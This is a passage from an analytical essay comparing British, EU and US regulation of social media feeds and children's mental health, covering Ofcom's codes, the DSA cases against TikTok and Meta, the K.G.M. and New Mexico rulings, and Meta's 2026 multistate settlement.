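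A platform that follows the codes is safe from enforcement on the points they cover. Ofcom's *Draft consolidated Protection of Children Code for user-to-user services* states that providers who implement the recommended measures "will be treated as complying" with the relevant duties. This gives engineers a checkable specification, which Leqi and Dean found missing from the law in 2022. But nobody has to test whether the measures improve children's mental health, so a filter could comply fully with the codes and still backfire, as one did when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested it on adults.

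### The first year of enforcement

The duties came into force on 25 July 2025, according to the government's guide to the *Online Safety Act*. Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms* (2026) reports that Ofcom reviewed the first nine months and found "no significant change" in the proportion of children encountering harmful content. Ofcom also found no evidence that the harm children reported had become less severe, and it repeatedly identified personalised feeds as a route to the content.

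The proportion of children exposed does not measure how much harmful content each child sees. Before the duties took effect, 59 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 reported encountering harmful content, according to Ofcom's *Volume 1 overview, scope and regulatory approach*. Suppose that 60 per cent of children see harmful videos each month, half of them seeing 2 videos and the other half 40. If a new filter cuts the 40 to 4, total viewings fall by 86 per cent, but the share of children exposed is still 60 per cent. The exposure figure therefore does not rule out an improvement for the most exposed children, although the unchanged reports of severity make a large improvement less likely.

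Ofcom did find reductions on some services, including YouTube, Pinterest and Facebook. Its review came before most of the pressure it put on several large platforms in spring 2026. In July 2026 it opened an investigation into whether TikTok was doing enough to protect children from harmful content (Tate, 2026, *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*). Opening an investigation is not a finding of breach. Meta, TikTok and X have brought legal challenges over Ofcom's powers.

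Some campaigners think Ofcom focuses too narrowly on harmful content. The children's rights group 5Rights welcomed the codes as a baseline but argued in *UK's regulator Ofcom launches the country's first Children's Online Safety Code* that the regulator must "look beyond harmful content". Molly Russell's father, Ian, has called on Ofcom to investigate the design features of TikTok and Instagram.

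### Risk assessment in the Digital Services Act

The DSA's main rules on risk apply to "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to identify and assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. One of the listed risks is "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", for adults as well as children. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems influence these risks. They must repeat the assessment every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks.

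Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. It gives examples, such as testing and adapting the recommender system, but the platform chooses which to use. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties.

In STPA's terms, the legislature has named the loss and left the platform to find the hazards and write the constraints. A platform might decide that its hazard is a feed full of videos about sadness, or three hours of scrolling after midnight, and it might choose a weak remedy for either. Enforcement then depends on whether the Commission can show that the analysis was careless or the remedy ineffective.

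Article 28 has a wider reach, requiring every online platform open to minors, apart from small businesses, to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this duty, recommender systems for minors should prioritise explicit signals, such as a choice of topics or a request to see less of something, over implicit ones, such as viewing time and clicks. Platforms should also prevent repeated exposure to content that could be risky for minors in large amounts, such as content that glorifies or trivialises anxiety or depression, and let minors reset their feeds.

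The guidelines also contain a short list of content, but they address repeated exposure to it, whereas the strictest British rule applies to a single video. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when it judges compliance with Article 28.

The Kuaishou data of De Toni and colleagues give some support to the preference for explicit signals, since viewing time was a poor indicator of what people wanted to avoid. However, a feed that relied only on explicit signals would have very little information about the many users who never press a button, and it would still show depressing videos to a child who asked for them.

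### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, as IT-Online reports, and against Meta on 16 May 2024. Proceedings can lead to preliminary findings, which set out the Commission's suspicions. The company may then read the file and reply, and a board of national regulators gives its view. The Commission can issue a final decision of non-compliance only after these steps, with a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

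TikTok Lite had a programme that rewarded users with points for watching and liking videos. After the Commission opened a separate investigation into it in April 2024, TikTok offered to withdraw the programme from the EU. In August the Commission made that promise legally binding, without finding that the company had broken the law.

The findings on TikTok's and Meta's main services were still preliminary in November 2026.

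| Date | Subject | Observable facts behind the concern about mental harm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok's addictive design | Minors' use at night, how often users open the app, how easily they dismiss time limits |
| 10 July 2026 | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Minors' use at night, how easily teenagers dismiss time limits |
| 6 November 2026 | "Rabbit holes" in TikTok's "For You" feed | Repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image, and the weak effect of user controls |

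The February finding concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says TikTok's risk assessment disregarded night-time use and frequent opening of the app as signs of compulsive use. It cites research that constant rewards can reduce self-control. The Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective screen-time breaks, disable infinite scroll over time and adapt its recommender. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that TikTok was the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU, and that 7 per cent of 12- to 15-year-olds spent four to five hours a day on it. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*.

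These facts do not directly show mental harm. The figure for use after midnight could reflect TikTok's popularity as well as its design, and a teenager awake at that hour may have been sleeping badly before opening the app. But the Commission claims that TikTok failed to examine an obvious warning sign, which is easier to establish than a claim that the app made teenagers ill.

The Commission made similar objections to Meta in July (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It suggested that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommenders less focused on engagement (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*). Meta replied that the findings did not accurately account for the steps it had taken to protect teenagers (The Irish Times, *EU warns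 Meta over Facebook and Instagram's addictive feeds*, 2026). Later that year, Meta made commitments that should close a separate case about tools for reporting illegal content, but the case on addictive design continued (TechCentral.ie, *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*).

In both cases the Commission wants screen breaks. Any such measure needs testing because it could backfire, as the bedtime campaign did in Luo and colleagues' study.

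### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The November finding is the most relevant to a feed that must not deepen depression. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a loop in which interacting with one kind of video brings more of the same. When the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, the repetition can damage mental health, particularly that of minors and vulnerable adults. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission alleges TikTok did not adequately assess the risk, as Article 34 requires, or take effective measures against it, as Article 35 requires.

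The Commission accepts that TikTok has safeguards but considers them ineffective. TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed do too little, refreshing it helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. One reason is that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to express requests, as Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains. Suppose that pressing the button takes 1 point from a topic and each full viewing adds 0.2. Someone who presses it once and then watches six more videos on the topic has a net score of +0.2, and the topic comes back. (The real weights are not public.)

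The Commission therefore suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on stated preferences and test the algorithm regularly. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok, in a statement to Reuters, called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users direct control over what they saw.

According to Martin, investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including videos from the "SkinnyTok" and "what I eat in a day" trends. TikTok's own risk assessments had already identified some of the problems.

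This evidence can show how often the feed repeats a subject and whether a button works. The link from repetition to worse mental health rests on expert judgement and earlier research. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, cites two Amnesty International studies that found the feed could draw children interested in mental health into depressive and suicidal content. Young people and bereaved parents also told Amnesty that the feed had made teenagers' struggles worse. Their accounts describe this kind of harm but cannot isolate the feed's effect.

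TikTok may have been able to measure how its safety changes affected users' moods. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Martin, the company kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If it assigned users to this group at random, it could have measured the effect by giving both groups a mood questionnaire. The same report shows the danger of such an experiment, because the control group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

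The Commission keeps its testing methods secret because, officials say, platforms could otherwise game the tests. This is a reasonable application of Goodhart's law, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the tests. TikTok's right to inspect the evidence therefore becomes the main check on the tests' quality.

### Two ways to prove a breach

Neither law requires proof that a particular person became more depressed. Two hypothetical feeds each show a 15-year-old 500 videos in a week. The first contains one video with instructions for self-harm and 499 about football. The second contains 300 videos about sadness and loneliness, none of which encourages self-harm.

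The first feed clearly fails under the British list, though a single video would not prove a breach, because the duty concerns the platform's systems and processes. The second might pass if its videos are mostly sad songs and stories about break-ups, which may fall outside all three classes. If they promote despair, the platform has to make them less prominent. Under the DSA the second feed is more worrying, and the Commission's case against TikTok is about feeds of this kind. The Commission would still have to show that TikTok had failed to assess or reduce the risk.

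| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must observe | What each item contains and whether the user is a child | How the whole service works and what the platform knew about its risks |
| Who defines the hazard | Parliament, with additions by Ofcom | The legislature names mental well-being; the platform identifies the hazards and the Commission can disagree |
| What proves a breach | Inadequate systems for keeping listed content from children | An inadequate assessment or ineffective measures |
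| Main gaps | Repeated items outside the list, compulsive use, lawful content shown to adults | No numerical limit, weak measures chosen by the platform, long proceedings |

The British approach is easier to apply to a new service because engineers can start from the list. Its weakness is that it can miss harm from combinations of items, which Milton and Chancellor showed with products that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Ofcom's inclusion of depression content helps, but the rule still depends on someone recognising each video as depression content. A feed can make a user feel worse through comparison with other people's bodies or holidays, even though no single holiday video would count as depression content.

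The European approach covers such a feed in principle, but the platform decides first what to measure and can choose something convenient. For example, it could report that only 2 per cent of all the videos it recommends are about sadness. That figure would be the same whether every user saw 10 such videos in a feed of 500, or one user in thirty saw 300 and the rest saw none. The Commission can reject an assessment that reports only the average, but this takes time. It issued its preliminary finding on rabbit holes more than two and a half years after opening the case.

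### Free expression and the regulators' replies

Concerns about free expression narrowed the British list before it became law. Earlier versions of the bill included duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults. Critics argued that platforms would remove lawful speech as a precaution, and the government dropped those duties in November 2022. The Act also requires platforms to have particular regard to freedom of expression when they choose safety measures.

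Limiting the rules to children answers only part of the objection. Platforms must use highly effective age checks, so adults may have to prove their age to see lawful content. Children also have reason to read about mental illness, particularly if they have it. If a platform fears a fine for missing a harmful video but faces no comparable penalty for hiding a helpful one, it has an incentive to filter too much. Ofcom's division of content into classes partly limits this problem, because platforms may keep most depression content in the feed at a lower rank.

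The loudest objection to the EU's approach comes from the Trump administration, which argues that the bloc is going too far in policing online content, The Irish Times reports. The Commission replies that it is regulating design. "We're not looking at individual content from a DSA point of view," Regnier said in February, and in November officials stressed that the TikTok case was not about removing videos.

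The reply is convincing for infinite scroll and autoplay, because these features work the same way whatever the videos are about. It is weaker for rabbit holes. A ban on using viewing time as a signal would treat all subjects alike, but few people would object to a feed that shows a keen cook 300 recipes. The Commission is concerned when the subject is sadness or body image, so someone has to decide which lawful subjects are risky in quantity. Limiting recommendations of such videos is a much smaller restriction than removing them, because users can still watch every video, but their creators would lose part of their audience.

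Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) raises a separate legal objection to the way the Commission works. It calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and sees the finding's importance as mainly strategic and symbolic. Article 35 lets a platform choose its measures, but the Commission's announcements name specific features to turn off. A company facing a fine of billions may comply before any court has decided whether the law requires those changes.

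Dittmer wants binding rules on design instead of quick fixes, and the Commission has moved in that direction. In September 2026 it proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Its effect would depend heavily on how "solely" is interpreted, since a platform could give viewing time a weight of 99 per cent and a child's stated preferences 1 per cent.

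The British government plans a blunter rule, a ban on social media for under-16s, which it expects to introduce in spring 2027. Platforms would have to establish each user's age, which they also can't observe directly but can check much more easily than mood. The ban would not cover 16- and 17-year-olds, and younger children would still use online games and messaging services, so campaigners want Ofcom to keep enforcing the content rules.

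## American courts and settlements in 2026: harm found, features constrained

In the United States, most of the pressure to change feeds in 2026 came from lawsuits. An American plaintiff seeking damages for an injury has to show that the product helped cause it, whereas the European Commission can find a breach without showing that anyone fell ill. Courts in California and New Mexico found that year that social media had harmed young people's mental health. The remedies that followed dealt with notifications, time limits and like counts, and left the ranking of posts mostly unchanged.

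### The verdict for K.G.M.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design or operation of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M. or Kaley. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and told the jury she was on social media "all day long" as a child. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

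Jurors blamed Meta and Google for a woman's depression and anxiety, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Her lawyers attacked the apps' endless feeds, videos that start by themselves and notifications that draw users back, rather than particular posts. The jurors were instructed to disregard the content she had watched.

The jury answered yes to all seven questions about Meta in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). It found that Meta was negligent and that this negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing harm to K.G.M. The other five questions concerned warnings, and the jury's findings included that Meta should have known Instagram was dangerous to minors and that its failure to warn them was also a substantial factor. Ten of the twelve jurors supported the verdict, one more than the law required. The jury awarded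 $3 million in compensatory damages and, after finding malice, oppression or fraud, another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70 per cent, or $4.2 million.

A substantial factor need not be the only cause or the main one. Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. The companies also argued that her medical records showed no diagnosis of addiction, according to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. Google said she had spent about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. Even if all of this was true, the design of the apps could still have contributed to her problems. The jurors had to judge what was likely, as the coroner did in Molly Russell's case.

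The verdict gives engineers little guidance. Jurors answered questions about the "design or operation" of Instagram as a whole, so Meta can't tell from their answers whether a feed that stops after 50 posts would have satisfied them. The verdict also didn't require Meta to change the app. Damages work like a penalty in a ranking formula, because a company can pay them and keep the design. Meta's share, $4.2 million, is about 0.002 per cent of the $217 billion in shareholders' equity that the jurors heard about. However, thousands of similar lawsuits against social media companies are pending, and losing 3,000 of them for the same amount each would cost Meta $12.6 billion.

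### Separating the scroll from the videos

The lawyers focused on design because American law gives platforms two protections. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment protects speech, and platforms argue that their choices about how to arrange other people's posts count as speech.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the immunity and First Amendment defences before the trial, in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). Meta had argued that infinite scroll only led K.G.M. to content, so any harm must have come from the content. Kuhl answered that a feature that compels someone to keep watching can itself cause harm, and that a platform is not immune just because the harm would not have happened without the content. On the First Amendment, she held that infinite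 scroll affects how people use an app whatever they are looking at, which makes it unlike an editor's selection of content.

A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to settle. A teenager watches dull videos for half an hour a day, whether or not the feed has an end. She watches appealing videos for one hour a day if the feed has an end and four hours if it doesn't. Adding an end would cut the four hours by three, and making the videos dull would cut them by three and a half. The four-hour sessions require both the endless feed and the appealing videos, so each side can correctly say that the other's explanation is incomplete. A rule that made platforms immune whenever content was a necessary cause would protect almost any design, because people use a feed only if it has content. But if platforms were liable whenever design was a necessary cause, the same reasoning might make a novelist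 liable for ending every chapter on a cliffhanger.

Critics fear the second result. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) warns that "all bets are off" if officials can persuade judges and juries that their target is product design. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, says K.G.M.'s lawyers found a way to "dodge" both protections by treating the apps as defective goods. New Mexico's lawyers answered this kind of criticism in their own case by saying they had targeted Meta's "conduct in designing and maintaining its products", according to the state's Department of Justice.

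The distinction between design and content is easier to defend for infinite scroll than for recommender systems, as is the European Commission's claim to regulate only design. A court could hardly decide whether a feed was too gloomy without considering its content. Recommender systems are among the features that K.G.M. blamed, according to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*.

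In June 2026 Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Meta and YouTube both filed notices of appeal in July (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*). The appeals may show whether higher courts accept the distinction between design features and content.

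### The evidence in New Mexico

New Mexico's case against Meta concerned a whole population and began with a jury trial on consumer protection, which ended the day before the Los Angeles verdict. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In May 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard further evidence, without a jury, on whether Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public. He ruled on 6 August that they were, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He found that the platforms were a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis and had contributed substantially to it. The case also covered the sexual exploitation of children, which much of the order addresses.

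Biedscheid first accepted that there was a crisis. Major depressive episodes among young people in New Mexico had more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. He then accepted several kinds of evidence that social media was partly responsible.

- Survey comparisons: high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less often.
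- Clinical experience: a child psychiatrist testified that social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30 per cent of the children her clinic treated.
- Published research: the psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies following adolescents over time link social media use to later depression, and that people who give it up or cut down become less depressed.
- Meta's own research: a presentation of August 2022 found behaviours associated with problematic use in 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users. It put late-night use that probably displaced sleep at 7.4 per cent.

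Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, gave the most specific figures. He estimated that 26 per cent of young people in the state with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. The figure for anxiety was 20 per cent. He also estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media, and that these children made up 21 per cent of all children with a concern. The last two figures imply that nearly half the age group had a concern, so the definition must have been broad.

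A standard formula for the share of cases due to an exposure is:

share = p × (R − 1) / (1 + p × (R − 1))

Here p is the proportion of people exposed, and R is the factor by which exposure multiplies their risk. If 70 per cent of young people are exposed and exposure multiplies the risk of depression by 1.5, the share is 0.35 / 1.35, or 26 per cent. These inputs are invented to match Ward's result. If half of the extra risk has another explanation, such as depressed teenagers spending more time online, R is 1.25 and the share falls to 15 per cent.

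Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the state's 2023 survey and also drew on published studies. But a survey from a single year is weak evidence about whether the scrolling or the depression came first, so his percentages are rough.

Three experts for Meta said that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who had considered the evidence as a whole. The legal test for causation was easier to meet than the experts' test, so his view and theirs conflict less than they seem to. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, a cause may be one of several if it is a significant link to the harm. He added that he would have reached the same conclusion without the percentages. He considered it highly probable that features that count popularity and encourage use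 at all hours would increase anxiety, depression and sleep loss.

Ward's figures cover social media as a whole, so they do not isolate Meta's contribution or its recommender's. According to a 2024 survey cited in the order, 73 per cent of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57 per cent used TikTok, compared with 50 per cent for Instagram and 20 per cent for Facebook. Biedscheid connected the harm to Meta by relying on school staff, who testified that Instagram caused more trouble in schools than any other platform, for example by spreading fights and bullying. A platform with a purely chronological feed could also cause that kind of trouble.

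### What the judge ordered and refused

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, in addition to the jury's $375 million. The fund includes $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. The state had proposed a 15-year plan, but he limited spending to five years, excluded money for new clinics, and reduced the total because other companies shared responsibility.

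The fund deals with depression more directly than any other part of the order. Clinicians can screen and treat a teenager without working out whether Instagram made that teenager ill. The money may therefore help people whom no change to the feed would help, but it does not make the feed safer.

The order also changes the apps for users under 18 in New Mexico.

| Measure | Decision | Judge's main reasons |
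|---|---|---|
| Notifications at night (10 p.m. to 7 a.m.) and in school hours | Meta must stop most of them | They have little connection with content |
| Like counts | Meta must hide them unless a parent agrees otherwise | They are Meta's own feature and do not alter posts |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | No change | They affect how content appears, and rivals use them too |
| Recommendation of content | No change | Vague requests, interference with the business, the First Amendment and Section 230 |
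| An independent child safety monitor | Refused | The state had not defined what the monitor would measure |
| Stricter age checks for young children | Refused | Federal children's privacy law, and the burden on Meta alone |

There is also a time limit of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, an average of three hours a day. It would restrict the heaviest users, since the top 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or 145 hours in a 30-day month. But because the limit is monthly, a teenager could spend nearly 13 hours a day on the apps for the first week before reaching it.

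Biedscheid relied on disclosure and education to address much of the remaining harm, describing them as essential where the law and the limits of his jurisdiction prevented him from acting more directly. For instance, Meta must show new teenage users screens about using its apps safely, which may explain "rabbit holes" and how to reset the algorithm.

### Why the algorithm stayed the same

Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could give well-being more weight in its ranking goals, ask users more often what they value, rely less on implicit signals, and measure value over longer periods. Biedscheid found that recommendations could create harmful feedback loops, but he granted no relief on the design of the algorithm.

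One reason was that the state's requests would have directly changed how Meta displays content, which the judge thought would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He had already ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim, because that claim concerned the effects of Meta's features. The two conclusions are compatible, since a court can hold a company responsible for the overall effect of its product without telling it how to arrange lawful posts. But they left him unable to remedy some of the harm he had found. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, blamed outdated federal laws, according to the radio station KANW (2026).

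Biedscheid also called the requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He objected that the state had not turned its concern into a standard that Meta could meet or fail. He did not say that mood was too hard to measure, and he had relied on statistics about depression throughout his findings.

He made the same point about the monitor, using Meta's analogy of its platforms as a factory and the harm to children as pollution. A monitor would normally measure named pollutants against set limits, but New Mexico wanted its monitor to choose both the pollutants and the limits. The formula for the Up-Next feed would have met this objection because it names a questionnaire, a baseline and a tolerance. It might not have met the objection about speech, since Meta would probably have had to change what its feed shows to comply. But a rule that sets a result and leaves the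 method to the company interferes less with editorial choices than an order to rank posts in a particular way, and the state did not offer the judge such a rule.

The order contains one hard limit on a recommender. Meta may not recommend the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who is not already connected to them. Biedscheid found that recommended connections between adults and adolescents created the most significant harm in cases of exploitation. Engineers can check every recommendation against this rule if they know the users' ages. Biedscheid also required detection of new images of child sexual abuse to improve by at least 5 per cent on a baseline over five years, but he set no comparable numerical target for depression.

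Meta said it would appeal, which could delay payment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*. The five-year period for the other measures also pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### The settlement with 47 states

Later that month Meta accepted broader limits than Biedscheid had imposed. It was on trial in a federal court in California, where several states accused it of deceiving the public and designing harmful features. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in June that a trial was needed to resolve factual disputes, JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports. On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). Texas made a separate agreement, and New Mexico had its own case. Florida did not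 join the settlement, and its attorney general called the payments "peanuts", according to the Free Speech Center.

Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement within hours of its filing (WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Meta admits no wrongdoing, and the settlement does not set a legal standard of care for places that did not join. It also does not resolve lawsuits by injured individuals and school districts, according to PPC Land.

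New Jersey's attorney general valued the settlement at between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion. According to EPIC, a privacy group, Meta owes about 30 per cent of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments. If they refuse, Meta keeps about $5 billion but has to compete for teenagers against apps without the same limits.

The settlement and the New Mexico order cover many of the same features.

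| | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day by default, which only a parent can increase |
| Night | Most notifications off, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Apps blocked by default, midnight to 6 a.m. |
| School hours | Most notifications off | Most notifications off by default |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | No change | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can make that the default |
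| Feed | No change | Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalised, and parents can make that the default |
| Checking | Reports by Meta twice a year | An independent auditor |

Meta says teenagers will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and further prompts when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day. The settlement could cover autoplay and the feed because Meta agreed to it, so no court had to decide whether it could impose those terms without Meta's consent.

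The terms that affect the recommender are the weakest, because they are optional. The states had accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of promoting a feature called "Take a Break" that very few teenagers used. Few may use the non-personalised feed either, and the rest will keep their current ranking. Even those who switch may not be fully protected. A girl who follows twenty accounts about hopelessness will still see their posts in a chronological feed, though she will no longer be recommended similar posts from strangers.

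### California's feed law and a federal bill

California has gone further by restricting the personalised feed itself. SB 976, a state law passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law broadly defines this as a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device. The definition doesn't depend on addiction or mood, so it covers a minor's personalised recipe feed but not a stream of gloomy videos that is the same for everyone. Engineers can easily check whether a feed qualifies because they only have to look at the data that the ranking uses.

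Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges what the company calls the law's "personalized feeds restrictions". Under an earlier decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, Meta itself had to take part in any challenge to how these sections apply to it. The Ninth Circuit had also blocked the law's rule on like counts on First Amendment grounds. Biedscheid later treated like counts as one of the features least connected with content, so judges disagree even about which features are safe to regulate.

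An attempt to block California's SB 976 failed in August 2026, the same month as the New Mexico order. Biedscheid had said that legislators or the executive should set limits on industry-wide features such as infinite scroll. SB 976 is legislation of that kind and applies to Meta's rivals as well, but like any statute it must comply with the First Amendment.

The Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill, comes closer to naming the hidden state. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The version reintroduced in the Senate in May 2025 would require platforms to take reasonable care, when they design features, to prevent certain foreseeable harms to minors. These harms include depressive and anxiety disorders, but only if they have "objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable symptoms" and are related to compulsive use.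 A House version from December 2025 left out this duty of care.

The Senate's wording excludes ordinary sadness, but like any clinical cutoff it also excludes people who get worse without reaching a diagnosis. It may also miss a teenager who becomes clinically depressed after comparing herself with other girls on Instagram for ten minutes a day, because such brief use is unlikely to count as compulsive. The text does not specify how many such cases a platform may cause. Like the British and European laws, it would set a standard for the company's conduct, and a court would have to decide afterwards whether the company had taken reasonable care.

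### Whether limits on features protect anyone

An inspector can check most of these measures in a few hours. To test the night block, for example, the inspector could open an account for a fictional 15-year-old and try to use it at 1 a.m. The measures also avoid the errors and privacy risks of screening users for depression.

Meta needs to know which users are teenagers to apply the limits. A 15-year-old who has registered as a 25-year-old will escape them unless Meta's software detects the false age. Many of the changes in New Mexico depend on age verification, PBS notes, and federal privacy law restricts what a court can order for children under 13.

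Even perfect compliance would not show that anyone was less depressed. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announces changes that "will reduce the risk of harm". This is a prediction, though a reasonable one, particularly for sleep. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, leaving Instagram altogether improved adults' emotional state only slightly. A two-hour limit is a milder change, although teenagers may respond differently. If the limit had half the effect, or about 0.02 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 39,000 people per group to detect it.

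A teenager who reaches the limit may open TikTok instead, much as the adults in that experiment switched to other apps. The limit might also deprive a lonely teenager of company after two hours if a parent refuses to extend it. Biedscheid accepted that social media helps members of marginalised groups find a community when they have none nearby.

Researchers could learn more if someone measured mood while the changes took effect. Meta has six months to make them, according to PPC Land, which is enough time to survey teenagers beforehand. The best test would introduce the limits for randomly chosen users first and send both groups the same questionnaire. If Meta applied the limits only where it had to, researchers could also compare teenagers in Florida, which did not settle, with those in neighbouring Georgia and Alabama. That comparison would be less reliable, because a hurricane or a new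 state law on phones in schools could affect only one side of the border. The New Mexico order helps somewhat with access to data, because it requires Meta to keep its research library open and lets university review boards, not Meta, decide which researchers may use it.
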